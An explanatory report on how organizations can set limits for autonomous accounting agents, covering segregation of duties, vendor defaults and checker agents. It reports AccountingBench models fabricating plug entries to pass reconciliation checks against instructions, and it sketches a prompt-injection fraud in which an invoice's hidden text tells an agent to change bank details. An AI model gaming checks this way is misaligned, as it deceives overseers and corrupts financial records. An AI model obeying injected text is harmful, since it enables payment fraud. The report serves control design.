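# Eliciting an organization's risk tolerance for autonomous accounting agents

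## What is an organization's risk tolerance for an accounting agent?

An accounting agent is software, built on a language model, that does bookkeeping or finance work by calling tools such as a ledger, a mailbox or a payment system. It can read an emailed invoice, choose the account that the cost belongs to, record the cost in the books and, in some products, pay the supplier. Some of its actions wait for a person's approval, while others are unattended, meaning they take effect before anyone has looked at them. An organization's risk tolerance for an agent is the most error or loss the organization will accept from one kind of unattended action, such as recording small supplier invoices.

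The products now on sale depend on someone knowing this limit. In July 2026 the company Payouts.com launched agents that process invoices, execute payouts and reconcile transactions. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that they ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. In November the finance platform Aion launched an agent that pays bills, chases unpaid invoices and prepares month-end close reports (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit*). Preset limits are only as good as the reasons for choosing them, and those reasons differ considerably between organizations.

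### One purchase, from order to bank statement

Two hypothetical organizations use the same accounting agent, and each buys $3,800 of cardboard boxes from a supplier it has used for years. Firm A is a listed manufacturer. Each month its accounts staff compare every supplier's statement, which lists the supplier's bills and the payments it has received, with the ledger. Firm B is a small charity that packs food parcels. A volunteer treasurer keeps its books and rarely checks supplier statements.

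The purchase starts with a purchase order for 2,000 boxes at $1.90 each. An agent can draft and send the order. When the boxes arrive, someone counts them and records the receipt. The agent can follow up on a missing record, but it can't count the boxes.

Then the supplier emails an invoice, and the agent reads off the supplier's name, the date, the amount and the individual lines. Many organizations already run this step without people, according to Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*. Next comes the three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. If all three show 2,000 boxes and the invoice price matches the order price, the invoice is good to pay. Invoices often lack an order number, and language models handle these better than older software does. Microsoft gave January 2026 as the public preview date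 for a feature of its Payables Agent, the invoice agent in its Business Central accounting software. The feature finds the likely order when an invoice carries no unique reference.

The agent now codes the invoice, which means it picks the ledger account, in this case packaging costs. Posting the invoice enters it in the ledger, raising both packaging costs and the amount owed to suppliers by $3,800. Paying it clears the debt and takes $3,800 out of the bank. Payment can be hard for software to handle, because a business that approves invoices in its accounting system may still have to pay them on several suppliers' websites. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) that agents have begun to make these payments too.

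Last, someone reconciles the bank account by comparing the bank's record with the ledger. An agent can match the $3,800 withdrawal to the recorded payment and list any unmatched transactions.

So one agent could, in principle, handle nearly everything except the counting. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, the ledger and payment systems can bring controls that were separate for decades under a single identity. Segregation of duties, which divides a transaction so that no one party controls all of it, therefore rules out giving one agent some combinations of these steps, whatever the organization's risk tolerance.

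### Drafting, posting and paying

The steps differ in how easily someone can undo them.

A draft changes nothing in the accounts, and deleting a bad one takes a few seconds. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent only creates drafts and never posts an invoice by itself. A person must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and must also approve any new supplier.

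A posted entry is harder to remove because accountants do not normally erase it. They post a second entry that cancels it, and both stay on record. This is routine while the month is open. Once the month has closed and managers or investors have read the figures, accountants record the correction in a later period and somebody has to explain it.

The number of people who see an entry before it posts matters too. In *Reviewing AI in Finance Processes*, the accounting firm BDO compares three ways of recording the same invoice. In the traditional workflow, a preparer writes the journal entry and a reviewer posts it. In the second, AI writes the entry, the preparer checks and submits it, and the reviewer posts it, so two people still see it. In the third, AI writes and submits the entry, and only the reviewer sees it before it posts. BDO treats the third as a different workflow that may need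 additional audit attention. Unattended posting goes further by removing the reviewer as well.

Paying is the hardest task to undo, because getting money back depends on whoever received it. A long-standing supplier will usually credit an overpayment against the next order, but a fraudster who emailed new bank details will not return the money. According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), Aion's agent holds every payment until someone with approval rights signs in to Aion and approves it there. Typing "yes" to the agent in a chat does not release a payment. Small businesses seem to share this caution, as PYMNTS found them more interested in using AI to keep track of bills than to pay them.

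How reversible an action is depends partly on the software and the bank, and partly on what the organization checks afterwards, because an error can't be undone until someone finds it. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) describes a corporate accounting team whose AI process automatically accrued expenses (recorded costs before the bills for them arrived) by extrapolating from past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and failed to record that month's cost. The team caught the omission because it compared actual figures with expected ones at month-end, but the error still prolonged the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. Without that comparison, the omission could have stood for much longer.

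### Appetite, tolerance and their neighbours

The usual vocabulary for such limits comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is run jointly by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO defines risk appetite as the "amount of risk, on a broad level," that an entity "is willing to accept in pursuit of value", and risk tolerance as the "acceptable level of variation relative to achievement of a specific objective" (quoted in Rittenberg and Martens, 2012, *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*). Risk tolerance is best expressed in the same units as the objective.

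One of their examples is a maker of engineered wood products that competes on price. It has a fairly high appetite for product defects if cheaper raw materials bring savings, but no one on the production floor could act on that. They can act on the tolerance, which sets a target of one flaw per 1,000 board feet and allows up to 1.5 flaws if the cheaper materials save at least 10%.

For an accounting agent, a risk appetite might be "We accept some bookkeeping errors in exchange for a faster close," and a matching tolerance might be no more than two duplicate postings per thousand invoices. *Risk Appetite*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, reproduces a later COSO wording that refers to the "types and amount" of risk. The addition of "types" is useful here because a firm can be relaxed about costs recorded in the wrong account and very strict about money sent to the wrong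 bank.

COSO's internal control framework treats risk tolerance as a precondition of internal control rather than a part of it, so a firm should know what it can accept before it designs the checks. Many firms will instead have to work out their tolerance from habits and hunches. Rittenberg and Martens cite a 2011 survey in which fewer than half of respondents had a formal process for developing and communicating risk appetite, and they describe managers and boards as having "implicit feelings" about it. Someone has to make those feelings explicit before an agent can use them.

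Three other terms are easy to confuse with tolerance.

Materiality is the size at which an error could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. COSO notes that tolerance in financial reporting usually takes this form, and it leaves the exact definition to regulators and standard-setters. A $3,800 error is immaterial to a listed manufacturer like Firm A, but an error of several million dollars may be material. Materiality is a rather crude guide to what an agent may do unattended, because software repeats its mistakes, and a thousand duplicate invoices of $3,800 come to $3.8 million. Materiality also concerns what readers of the accounts would conclude, whereas a firm may want to recover losses too small for any investor to notice.

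A delegation of authority is a document that states who may commit the organization to what, usually by role and amount. Firm A's might let plant managers buy supplies but allow only the board to approve property leases.

An approval limit is one figure in such a scheme, such as the $10,000 up to which a plant manager may approve a purchase. The manager's limit is unsuitable for the agent because it is based on trust in a person's judgment about whether the plant needs the purchase, not on how many wrong postings the firm would tolerate. Emett recommends that firms define posting authority by role and assess the materiality of automated transactions. Under that approach, the agent would have its own limit, justified separately.

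### Allow, ask or never

A risk tolerance covers many actions over a period, but the agent proposes actions one at a time, and each needs an answer. The organization therefore has to find out and write down a rule that takes a proposed action and its circumstances and returns one of three answers. *Allow* means the action runs unattended. *Ask* means it stops for a person's approval. *Never* means the agent must not do it, even if someone in the office approves.

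The circumstances that matter most are the amount, the supplier, the account, the entity (which company in a group, or which fund in a charity) and the date. The invented rules below show how Firm A might treat posting its invoice for boxes. The first row is the ordinary case, and each later row changes one circumstance.

| Amount | Supplier | Account | Entity | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
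| $3,800 | known | packaging | parent company | open month | allow |
| $38,000 | known | packaging | parent company | open month | ask |
| $3,800 | first invoice | packaging | parent company | open month | ask |
| $3,800 | known | legal settlements | parent company | open month | ask |
| $3,800 | known | packaging | newly acquired subsidiary | open month | ask |
| $3,800 | known | packaging | parent company | closed month | never |

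The amount is the same in five of the six rows, so a single dollar threshold would get most of this wrong.

Rules can also depend on the software's confidence. In one of Emett's examples, a reconciliation agent posts automatically only when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and the item triggers no policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue for a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, a sensible precaution against "threshold creep", another risk on Emett's list, in which small adjustments lead to over-automation. The design is sound, but only the organization can decide how many errors above the threshold are acceptable, and the threshold can't be validated without that decision.

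### One invoice at two firms

Suppose the supplier hears nothing and sends the boxes invoice again under a slightly different reference. The agent treats it as a new invoice and posts it, and the organization pays the supplier twice in the next payment run.

At Firm A, a clerk sees that the next supplier statement shows one invoice where the ledger shows two. The clerk asks for a credit, the supplier takes $3,800 off the next order, and the correction takes perhaps half an hour. Firm B, a charity, makes the same error, but nobody there compares the two records. The supplier may point out the overpayment, or the treasurer may happen to find it a year later. If nobody notices, the charity loses $3,800 of donated money.

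If a vendor ships the agent with *allow* as the default for such invoices, it puts Firm B at risk. A default of *ask* protects Firm B if the treasurer actually reviews the invoices, but it makes Firm A pay staff to look for errors that its monthly check would mostly catch anyway. Rittenberg and Martens write that no standard risk appetite applies to all organizations and that none is the "right" one.

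A slider from cautious to bold would not solve the problem either, because Firm B is not stricter than Firm A about everything. COSO observes that management has wide discretion over tolerance where no outside requirements apply, and must otherwise set it within the relevant laws and standards. Firm A publishes accounts for investors, so it may refuse an unattended adjustment on the last day of a quarter that Firm B would allow. Firm B may hold a grant that the donor has restricted to one program. Charging $3,800 to the wrong fund could breach the terms of that grant, while a similar error between two of Firm A's packaging accounts would matter to almost no one.

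How often an agent errs is separate from how much error a firm accepts. Suppose testing at both firms shows that the agent posts one invoice in 500 twice. Firm A might find that rate acceptable and Firm B might not, without either misreading the test. Either quantity can also change without the other. If the vendor cuts the rate to one in 5,000, the agent may come within Firm B's limit although the treasurer's views have not changed. If Firm B instead finds a second volunteer to check statements every month, it can reasonably accept more errors from the same agent because it will recover more of the money.

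Even the error rate may not be the same from one firm to another. Microsoft notes that its agent's account suggestions improve with historical transaction data and that companies with little history receive fewer suggestions. A charity with a few dozen invoices a year should be wary of an accuracy figure from a manufacturer with thousands. Each firm has to measure the error rate on its own invoices and decide what rate it will accept, which depends largely on what a review costs and how much loss the review prevents.

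## Where have agents' default settings clashed with local accounting policy?

A firm that has never written down limits on what its accounting software may do starts with the vendor's default settings. It may work out its own policy only when the software does something nobody at the firm would have allowed. Customers of Xero and Intuit's QuickBooks, two accounting products popular with small businesses, have described many such cases on the vendors' public forums.

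Most of these complaints are about software that reconciled bank statement lines without supervision, recording transactions that had already happened. A wrong entry can mark an unpaid invoice as paid or put the wrong figure on a tax return, even though it moves no money.

### How Xero reconciles a bank line

Xero began rolling out a beta of Auto Bank Reconciliation, which runs on its AI assistant, JAX, in November 2025. Xero's *Get a clearer view of your finances, faster* (2025) set a goal of automatically reconciling more than 80% of customers' bank statement lines. The feature is off by default, and users turn it on for individual bank accounts.

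In *Auto bank rec*, a Xero forum thread about matching, a staff member explained the four methods the software uses. The table applies them to a $3,800 payment for cardboard boxes.

| Method | What the software goes by | The boxes payment |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | a bank rule that the firm wrote | a rule sends all payments to this supplier to packaging costs |
| Match | a bill or invoice with the same payee and amount | the payment settles the supplier's open $3,800 bill |
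| Memory | how the firm reconciled similar lines before | the firm coded its last six payments to this supplier to packaging costs |
| Prediction | how other Xero customers reconciled similar lines | other businesses code payments to this supplier to packaging costs |

Prediction relies on anonymized transactions from across Xero's customer base, so a firm with a short history can still get predictions. Whatever the method, Xero says the software reconciles a line only when confidence in the result is high, and otherwise shows a suggestion and leaves the line for a person. As of August 2026, the feature was still in beta and had reconciled more than 100 million transactions, according to Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026).

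The default is *allow* when confidence is high and *ask* when it isn't. Confidence here means how likely an entry is to be correct, not whether the firm permits it. For example, the software may be 99% sure that a payment was for packaging, and be right, but the entry still breaks policy if the firm records no cost until the receipt is on file. Some of the complaints below are about policy violations like this one, and others are about plain mistakes.

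### Which jobs users wanted to hand over

The long Xero forum thread *JAX Auto reconcile bank rules only* began with a user who wanted the software to apply bank rules but not match payments to open bills and invoices. The clients with the most to gain from automation had many unpaid items, and the user didn't want the AI "having a go" at those. Another user asked to set the level of automation for each bank account, such as bank rules only for the current account and everything for the PayPal account. Because small inaccuracies matter less to some clients than to others, an accountant proposed a checkbox for each method and a confidence slider, which would in effect have been a setting for risk tolerance.

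Users disagreed about which jobs were safe to automate. In Xero's *JAX* thread on setting parameters, one user reported that the software handled incoming payments well but misallocated so many outgoing ones that the firm had to disable it. Another wanted it for expenses only, because customers liked to pay in advance and the software closed their invoices before the user could record the prepayment. A third wanted to exclude payroll and payments on a director's loan account. Others wanted the feature to stop matching invoices and bills, but a user in the bank-rules thread complained that it was failing to match them.

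The first two of these users want opposite settings, both for sensible reasons. Xero's switch can't satisfy either of them because it is set for each bank account, and most firms receive and pay money through the same account.

Even a suggestion can conflict with local practice. In *How can I turn off AI in quickbooks*, a thread started by Barbara-Bales, a sole practitioner objected to prompts to email clients about overdue invoices. A court often has to approve this person's invoices, and a collection notice might go to a judge. QuickBooks only suggested the emails and left the user to send them, but they were never appropriate for this user, and the software had no way to detect that.

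### When two amounts are the same

Xero's staff describe a match as a document with the same payee and amount, but users report matches in which only the amount agreed. Several found that a payment from one customer had closed another customer's invoice. One user's software kept mixing up two customers because both had "City Council" in their names. QuickBooks users had similar trouble. CherylJua wrote in *how can I turn off all AI agents in processing transactions* that card receipts were posting automatically to the wrong customers when those customers owed the same amount.

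These errors are hard to spot because the totals can still be correct. If two customers each owe $50 and the second one pays, but the software closes the first one's invoice, the bank balance and the total customers owe are both correct. But the first customer's debt is missing from the list, and the second may get a reminder for a bill already paid. One Xero user reported that such a mismatch stopped an invoice from being collected automatically by card. In Barbara-Bales's thread, a QuickBooks user found five invoices in one month marked as paid although the money had not arrived.

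Part payments cause a similar problem. One firm often pays a 50% deposit on a bill, and a separate service, Ramp, records that payment in Xero. When the bank statement line arrived, Xero's software created a duplicate payment instead of reconciling the line with the existing one. This was probably because a 50% deposit leaves an equal balance. If the firm has paid $1,900 of a $3,800 bill, it still owes $1,900, so the bank line matches both the recorded payment and the remaining balance.

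How often this happens depends on the firm's prices. A user whose invoices rarely share a total said matching worked very well, but a business that sells hundreds of subscriptions at one price should expect a much higher error rate from the same software.

Many firms also review larger transactions more closely. One bookkeeper in the bank-rules thread checks the paperwork for everything over $75. Xero's descriptions of the feature mention a confidence condition but no amount limit, so a $7,500 entry that meets that condition goes through on the same terms as a $7.50 one.

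### Entries without a receipt

That bookkeeper objected mainly that the software doesn't check for a correct source document (the receipt or tax invoice behind a payment). The bookkeeper also said it added goods and services tax to purchases that carry none, and refused to work for any client who used the feature. Another user turned it off because it was reconciling transactions before the user had uploaded the receipts.

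Reconciling by hand had also served purposes that nobody had written into a policy. One Xero user had relied on unreconciled lines to show a client which paperwork was still missing, but automatic reconciliation cleared them. Another, quoted in Xero's *Automatic bank reconciliation beta*, an overview of requests on the forum, had always learned of payments by reconciling them. When the software did this silently, the user chased a customer for money that had already arrived.

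A request with 41 votes on the forum would deal with the missing receipts by limiting automatic reconciliation to transactions with an attachment, with exceptions for named suppliers. Xero's August 2026 release partly addressed the problem. A reviewer can now see and add documents beside a reconciled transaction, and the software can return to a bank line when a late bill turns up. Both changes help only after the entry is in the books, but these users' policies require holding the entry back until the document exists.

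### A cost that belonged to another entity

When one accountant's client paid to upgrade an electrical switchboard, Xero's software coded the cost to repairs and maintenance. The accountant said it belonged in an inter-entity account, which tracks what related entities owe each other, because the client's trust owned the building. The software's entry overstated the business's costs and omitted the trust's share.

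The accountant knew who owned the building, but the bank transaction would not have shown it. An electrician's bill is probably a repair for most businesses, so other customers' patterns would have led to the same wrong account, however confident the agent was in them. A firm in this position needs a rule that names the building or the supplier and sends those payments to a person.

This is only one accountant's report, and a business with one entity will never have this problem. The accountant still turned the feature off for every client. The accountant wrote that many clients see everything reconciled and assume the job is done, but don't see the extra reviewing and correcting the accountant has to do.

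### When memory overrides a rule

Bank rules are the closest thing in Xero to a written policy, but one user found that the software sometimes used its memory instead of the firm's rules. Another user had a clearing account (a holding account for card takings) that a few simple rules could handle, but Xero kept suggesting matches to invoices from an unrelated part of the business because the numbers happened to agree. This user wanted a setting that would always apply a rule if one fitted.

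The order matters most when a firm changes its policy. Suppose it has coded boxes to office supplies for two years and then writes a rule that sends them to packaging costs. If the agent's memory takes precedence over the rule, the agent will keep coding boxes to office supplies, and the firm may not notice because the entry looks familiar.

Xero's staff advise customers who see a wrong pattern to write a bank rule, or to undo the entry and reconcile it correctly so that the software learns. If the user's report is accurate, a bank rule can fail in the situation it is meant for. Correcting the entry changes what the software is likely to do next time, but it is less clear whether corrections can teach it a firm's limits. Xero now shows which method produced each entry, so a reviewer can at least filter for entries produced by memory or prediction and check those first.

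### Who can turn it off

Both a business and its outside accountant can switch on Xero's feature, which worries some accountants. One of them, in another thread (the *Auto bank rec* request about showing settings on the dashboard), feared that clients would turn it on without asking and create many corrections at tax time. Xero has since added a way to change the setting for all of an organization's bank accounts at once, and a history of who changed it and when. It has not added a default for new accounts or for several organizations together, so an accountant with eighty clients has to check each client's setting separately. Reviewers also cannot mark an entry as reviewed.

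Users wanted finer controls, and Xero replied that its teams were looking into a settings panel with more control over what drives automatic reconciliation. The company's August 2026 summary of new features did not include the panel. In late November, a year after the launch, the panel was still described as work in progress in both main threads.

As Intuit describes it, QuickBooks does less on its own. Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* says the agent can automatically match paychecks, payroll taxes and bills that went through Intuit's own payroll and bill-payment services. Other confident suggestions wait in a "ready to post" group until a user posts them, which takes one click for the whole group. In *Introducing your QuickBooks Online AI Accounting Agent*, an Intuit moderator, sofiamdc-2341, gives a different list, which consists of invoices paid through a payment link and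 transactions covered by the user's own rules. A business owner would need both pages to record what QuickBooks does unattended.

Some QuickBooks users wanted to turn the AI features off entirely. esomers recalled that matches used to wait for approval and complained that QuickBooks now "simply auto-posts" them. Support staff gave inconsistent answers to people who asked for an off switch. They told CherylJua that there was no way to turn off the AI agents, and they gave much the same reply to lansingaa in *I went to "Bank Transactions" today and it says Welcome to accounting*. But kat97, in *How do I turn off AI on my QuickBooks Online account?*, learned that users could return to the previous banking page, which lacked the AI categorization, though possibly only for a limited time. Spridget got similar advice in *How can I disable all AI features and the Business Feed?* and followed it.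 That option ended on May 8, 2026, when Intuit made the AI-powered bank feed standard for everyone, according to Insightful Accountant's *Intuit Bank Feeds Experience Transitions May 8, 2026*.

The staff may have overlooked a narrower setting, described in Intuit's *Automatically match QuickBooks Online product transactions*, that turns off automatic matching for Intuit's payroll, bill-payment and payment-processing services. Some accounts may not have it yet. These are largely the services on the two auto-post lists, so the setting probably controls much of what the agent does unattended. The users had asked how to turn off "AI", which also covers chat windows and pop-ups, and they got answers about AI in general. They might have got further by asking which entries can post without their approval and where to stop them.

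In 2026 Intuit also added something close to a *never* rule. According to Intuit's *Changelog*, when a user locks a ledger account, nobody can post to it by hand, QuickBooks stops suggesting it, and bank rules that use it stop running. Third-party apps can still post there, because Intuit did not want to break existing connections. An accounting agent from another vendor that connects as an app could write to an account that the firm believes is closed to posting.

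Other vendors have chosen more cautious defaults. In Workday's bank reconciliation, the AI suggests matches, and a person accepts them one at a time or in bulk.

### How common are these clashes?

People mostly visit such forums when something has gone wrong, so the threads can't show how often the defaults cause problems. The request for bank rules had only 59 votes in November 2026, and Xero has more than 4.9 million customers. Some complainants also praised parts of the feature.

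Xero's own survey of 203 small businesses and 120 accountants and bookkeepers, run in April 2026, is much more favourable. Xero reports that nearly three in four customers say the feature saves them time, but doesn't say whether the survey included people who had already switched it off. The survey and the complaints can easily both be right, since a bookkeeper may save four hours a week and still find costs in the ledger without receipts. Xero gives a count of transactions but no error rate. If the rate were 1%, 100 million reconciliations would include a million wrong ones, and most customers would still be happy most of the time.

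Intuit's figures, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Intuit Connect ON*, show that categorization accuracy rose from about 78% on the old bank feed to nearly 88% on the new one. That counts against some of the critics, though about one transaction in eight still gets the wrong category.

The users describe hours of rework, but none gives a dollar figure for a loss. This is only weak evidence that losses are small, because a firm has little reason to announce on a public forum that it paid a supplier twice or filed a wrong tax return, and it may not have found out yet.

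### When the accounts would not balance

No one had given Xero's software information about the trust that owned the building. In a 2025 experiment, however, AI models had clear instructions and did not follow them.

Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, built a test called AccountingBench from one year of a real software company's financial records. Models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified public accountant's. The strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025). The gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, over the following months. Lee's *AI In Accounting*, a summary from an accounting firm, reports that some models could not close even one month and that the models tended to slip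 into cash accounting, which records income and costs when money moves. The task called for accrual accounting, which records them when the company earns or incurs them.

The models kept passing their reconciliation checks while the books became less accurate. In a discussion from the technology forum Hacker News, copied on frontpage, Penrose explains that the models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to.

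For example, suppose a firm has posted a $3,800 invoice for boxes but has not recorded the payment, so the bank balance in its ledger is $3,800 too high. The correct fix is to find the payment and record it against the invoice. If a model's only goal is to pass the check, it can post $3,800 to miscellaneous expenses instead. The balances then agree, but the firm has counted the cost twice, and the invoice still looks unpaid, so someone may pay it again. Accountants call this a plug entry, and commenters in the discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers make them too.

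AccountingBench used models from mid-2025 and the books of one company, so its 15% figure is weak evidence about the agents now on sale. Accounting still isn't a solved problem, though. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top model in a 2026 test, met 56.4% of the expert grading criteria, according to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. The plug entries matter regardless of the score because the same model was writing the ledger and trying to pass the check on it. A firm that lets one agent do both can't treat a balanced account as evidence that the entries behind it are real.

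## Which limits does segregation of duties fix before anyone is asked?

Accounting departments try to segregate duties so that no one person both keeps the ledger and checks it, but the model in AccountingBench did both. A firm should work out what segregation of duties rules out for its agent before asking staff about their risk tolerance. Otherwise, a finance manager may spend an hour deciding how large a payment the agent may approve and release by itself, when the agent should not do both.

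### The four duties

Authorization is the decision to buy something or pay a bill. Custody is control over the assets, which for money means the ability to move it out of the bank. The other two duties, recording and reconciliation, are the posting and bank-matching steps in the box purchase.

Each separation blocks a different fraud or error:

- **Authorization and custody:** a manager who holds both can approve a bill from a relative's company and pay it.
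- **Authorization and recording:** a department head can charge an overspend to another department.
- **Authorization and reconciliation:** a manager can pass over an odd payment because it was the manager's own decision.
- **Custody and recording:** a cashier can take $3,800 and record it as packaging costs.
- **Custody and reconciliation:** a cashier can explain missing cash as a deposit that hasn't reached the bank yet.
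- **Recording and reconciliation:** a bookkeeper can repeat the misreading that caused the original mistake, or hide it with a plug entry.

When duties are divided, a thief needs an accomplice, and a second party can catch honest mistakes. An agent has no use for stolen money, but a fraudster can manipulate it, for example by emailing an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details. If this works, the fraudster can use every tool the agent has.

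### Four tools, six pairs

Suppose a vendor offers Firm A, the listed manufacturer, an agent with four tools. *Create supplier* adds or edits a supplier's record, including its bank details, so it controls who can receive money. *Approve invoice* authorizes a bill and, in many accounting programs, also posts it, which combines authorization and recording. *Release payment* is custody, and *reconcile bank* is reconciliation.

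| Pair of tools | What one holder could do | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Create supplier, approve invoice | invent a supplier and approve its bill, which then looks routine to whoever pays it | strong |
| Create supplier, release payment | swap a real supplier's bank details just before paying a genuine bill | strong |
| Approve invoice, release payment | approve a false or duplicate bill and pay it | strong |
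| Release payment, reconcile bank | send money out and hide the gap in the reconciliation | strong |
| Approve invoice, reconcile bank | miss or hide mistakes in its own approvals, though someone else still releases the money | moderate |
| Create supplier, reconcile bank | pass payments to a false supplier as normal, but only after others have approved and paid them | weak |

The ratings are judgments, and another firm might grade the last two pairs differently. The first three rows show more firmly that a firm needs at least three parties to handle a purchase properly, because creating suppliers, approving invoices and releasing payments all conflict strongly with one another. Whoever creates suppliers can also reconcile the bank, since those two duties conflict only weakly, but a firm with enough staff would use a fourth party.

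Firm A's agent can therefore hold only one of those three tools. The conflicts concern only actions that take effect, so the agent can still draft the supplier record, the invoice entry and the payment, provided that a different person approves each one.

### Permissions that look harmless one system at a time

The four tools often sit in different systems. Firm A might create suppliers in its purchasing software, approve invoices in its accounting software and release payments through its bank's website. Each system's administrator sees only one ordinary permission and approves it, so the agent can now invent a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it.

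Splitting the work among several agents doesn't necessarily solve this if one agent's action sets off the next. In the PwC article *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a technology company with separate agents for sales, revenue, purchasing and staff pay. No agent had conflicting access. When a deal closed, the agents posted the revenue, bought outside services to fulfil the contract and raised the salesperson's commission, but no person reviewed the economics of the whole transaction. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the deal's margin.

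Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company, so the case is best read as an illustration. It is also an unusual conflict of duties, since nobody was paying themselves. Nobody at the company could see both the margin and the commission before the payment. They propose assessing the combined actions of all the agents across the whole transaction, and giving each transaction an identifier that every system records. For Firm A, that means listing in one place everything its agents can do in any system, including what they can trigger other agents to do, and checking that list against the table.

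In *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (April 2026), KPMG similarly says that workflows in which one agent hands tasks to others can collapse separate roles into a single process. KPMG considers the risk greater when the agents share a model, because one flaw can bias them all. An agent may also rely on another's wrong output because checking it isn't part of its task. KPMG asks whether each agent has its own user ID or runs on a shared service account, which weakens the audit trail. Without separate IDs, Firm A could not show afterwards which agent approved an invoice and which paid it.

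### Who may change the agent's settings

The four duties leave out the person who configures the agent, who has a great deal of power over it. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), the February guidance that Emett co-wrote, recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its outputs. Suppose a clerk at Firm A reviews the invoices that fall below an agent's confidence threshold for posting, and can also lower that threshold. The clerk could lower it until a friend's invoice posts without review, and nobody else would see the invoice.

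Settings can also create conflicts by accident. COSO lists routing rules, which decide who receives which task, among the risks. If a rule sends each invoice to the person who knows most about the purchase, the person who ordered the goods will often end up approving the bill. COSO advises firms to simulate changes to routing rules before they go live and, as with posting thresholds, to have several people approve them.

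COSO says its guidance on generative AI doesn't repeat the established advice on segregating duties in accounting systems, which remains necessary. The guidance applies COSO's 2013 internal control framework to generative AI. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) points out that it is neither a new framework nor an update to the old one. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises against treating it as a rulebook and suggests matching the amount of review, approval and segregation to the risk of each use. A firm can therefore depart from the guidance's examples, but it still needs controls that work.

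### Limits a firm can't waive alone

How far a firm may depart from the table depends on who else has a say.

For companies listed in the United States, the main constraint is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Section 404(b) requires many of these companies to have an outside auditor attest to that assessment. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these audits. An amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026.

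Section 404 does not list forbidden pairs of tools. Firm A could argue, for instance, that an agent may both approve and pay courier bills under $50 because a monthly review would catch any total large enough to matter. But the argument has to be about whether an error could get into the accounts and stay there, so a finance director's comfort with the risk does not count as a reason.

The auditor's role may soon shrink. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring the attestation only for its largest category of companies. It would also raise the threshold for that category from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors, cites the SEC's estimate that about 60%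 of the companies now subject to the attestation would become exempt. Management at every public company would still have to make its own assessment, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes. A newly exempt company would therefore still need its reasoning about agents, though fewer people would check it.

Firm B, the food charity, also has outside limits, although it isn't listed. Its bank mandate, the agreement that tells the bank who may authorize payments, might require two named signatories. The treasurer can't make the agent one of them by changing a setting in the accounting software. A donor may require a named person to approve spending from a grant. Tax rules can also set limits. Many countries let a business reclaim sales tax only if it holds a valid invoice, even if its owner is relaxed about paperwork.

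"Alone" matters because Firm B can ask its bank for a new mandate or its donor for different terms. Each rule should therefore include its source, so that the charity knows whether to speak to its treasurer, bank or donor if it later wants to relax one.

The remaining choices are matters of preference to ask staff about: which duty Firm A gives the agent, whether it tolerates the weak conflict in the table, and how much extra review it pays for.

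### Could a second agent be the checker?

If an agent can't approve an invoice and also pay it, the obvious suggestion is to buy two agents.

There is a good case for using a second agent as the checker, because it can read every invoice, while a busy person reads a sample. COSO lists comparison across independent models as one way to validate AI outputs. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with models checking their own and one another's answers. It measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the share of all answers that were correct. If a model gets 80% of problems right, and 90% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points.

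The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checking helped most with mathematical and logical problems, which is encouraging for jobs such as adding up invoice lines.

How much a checker helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

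*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The same formula works for bad invoices. Suppose Firm A receives 1,000 of them over several years. Its agent wrongly accepts 10% of them, and its checker 5%. If their errors are independent, ρ is zero and 5 bad invoices get past both. If the agent also accepts every bad invoice the checker accepts, 50 get past both.

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within a family. At those values, 22 or 29 of the bad invoices, respectively, would get through, compared with 100 if the agent worked alone. The checker is therefore well worth having, but a firm that assumed independence would expect only 5 to get through.

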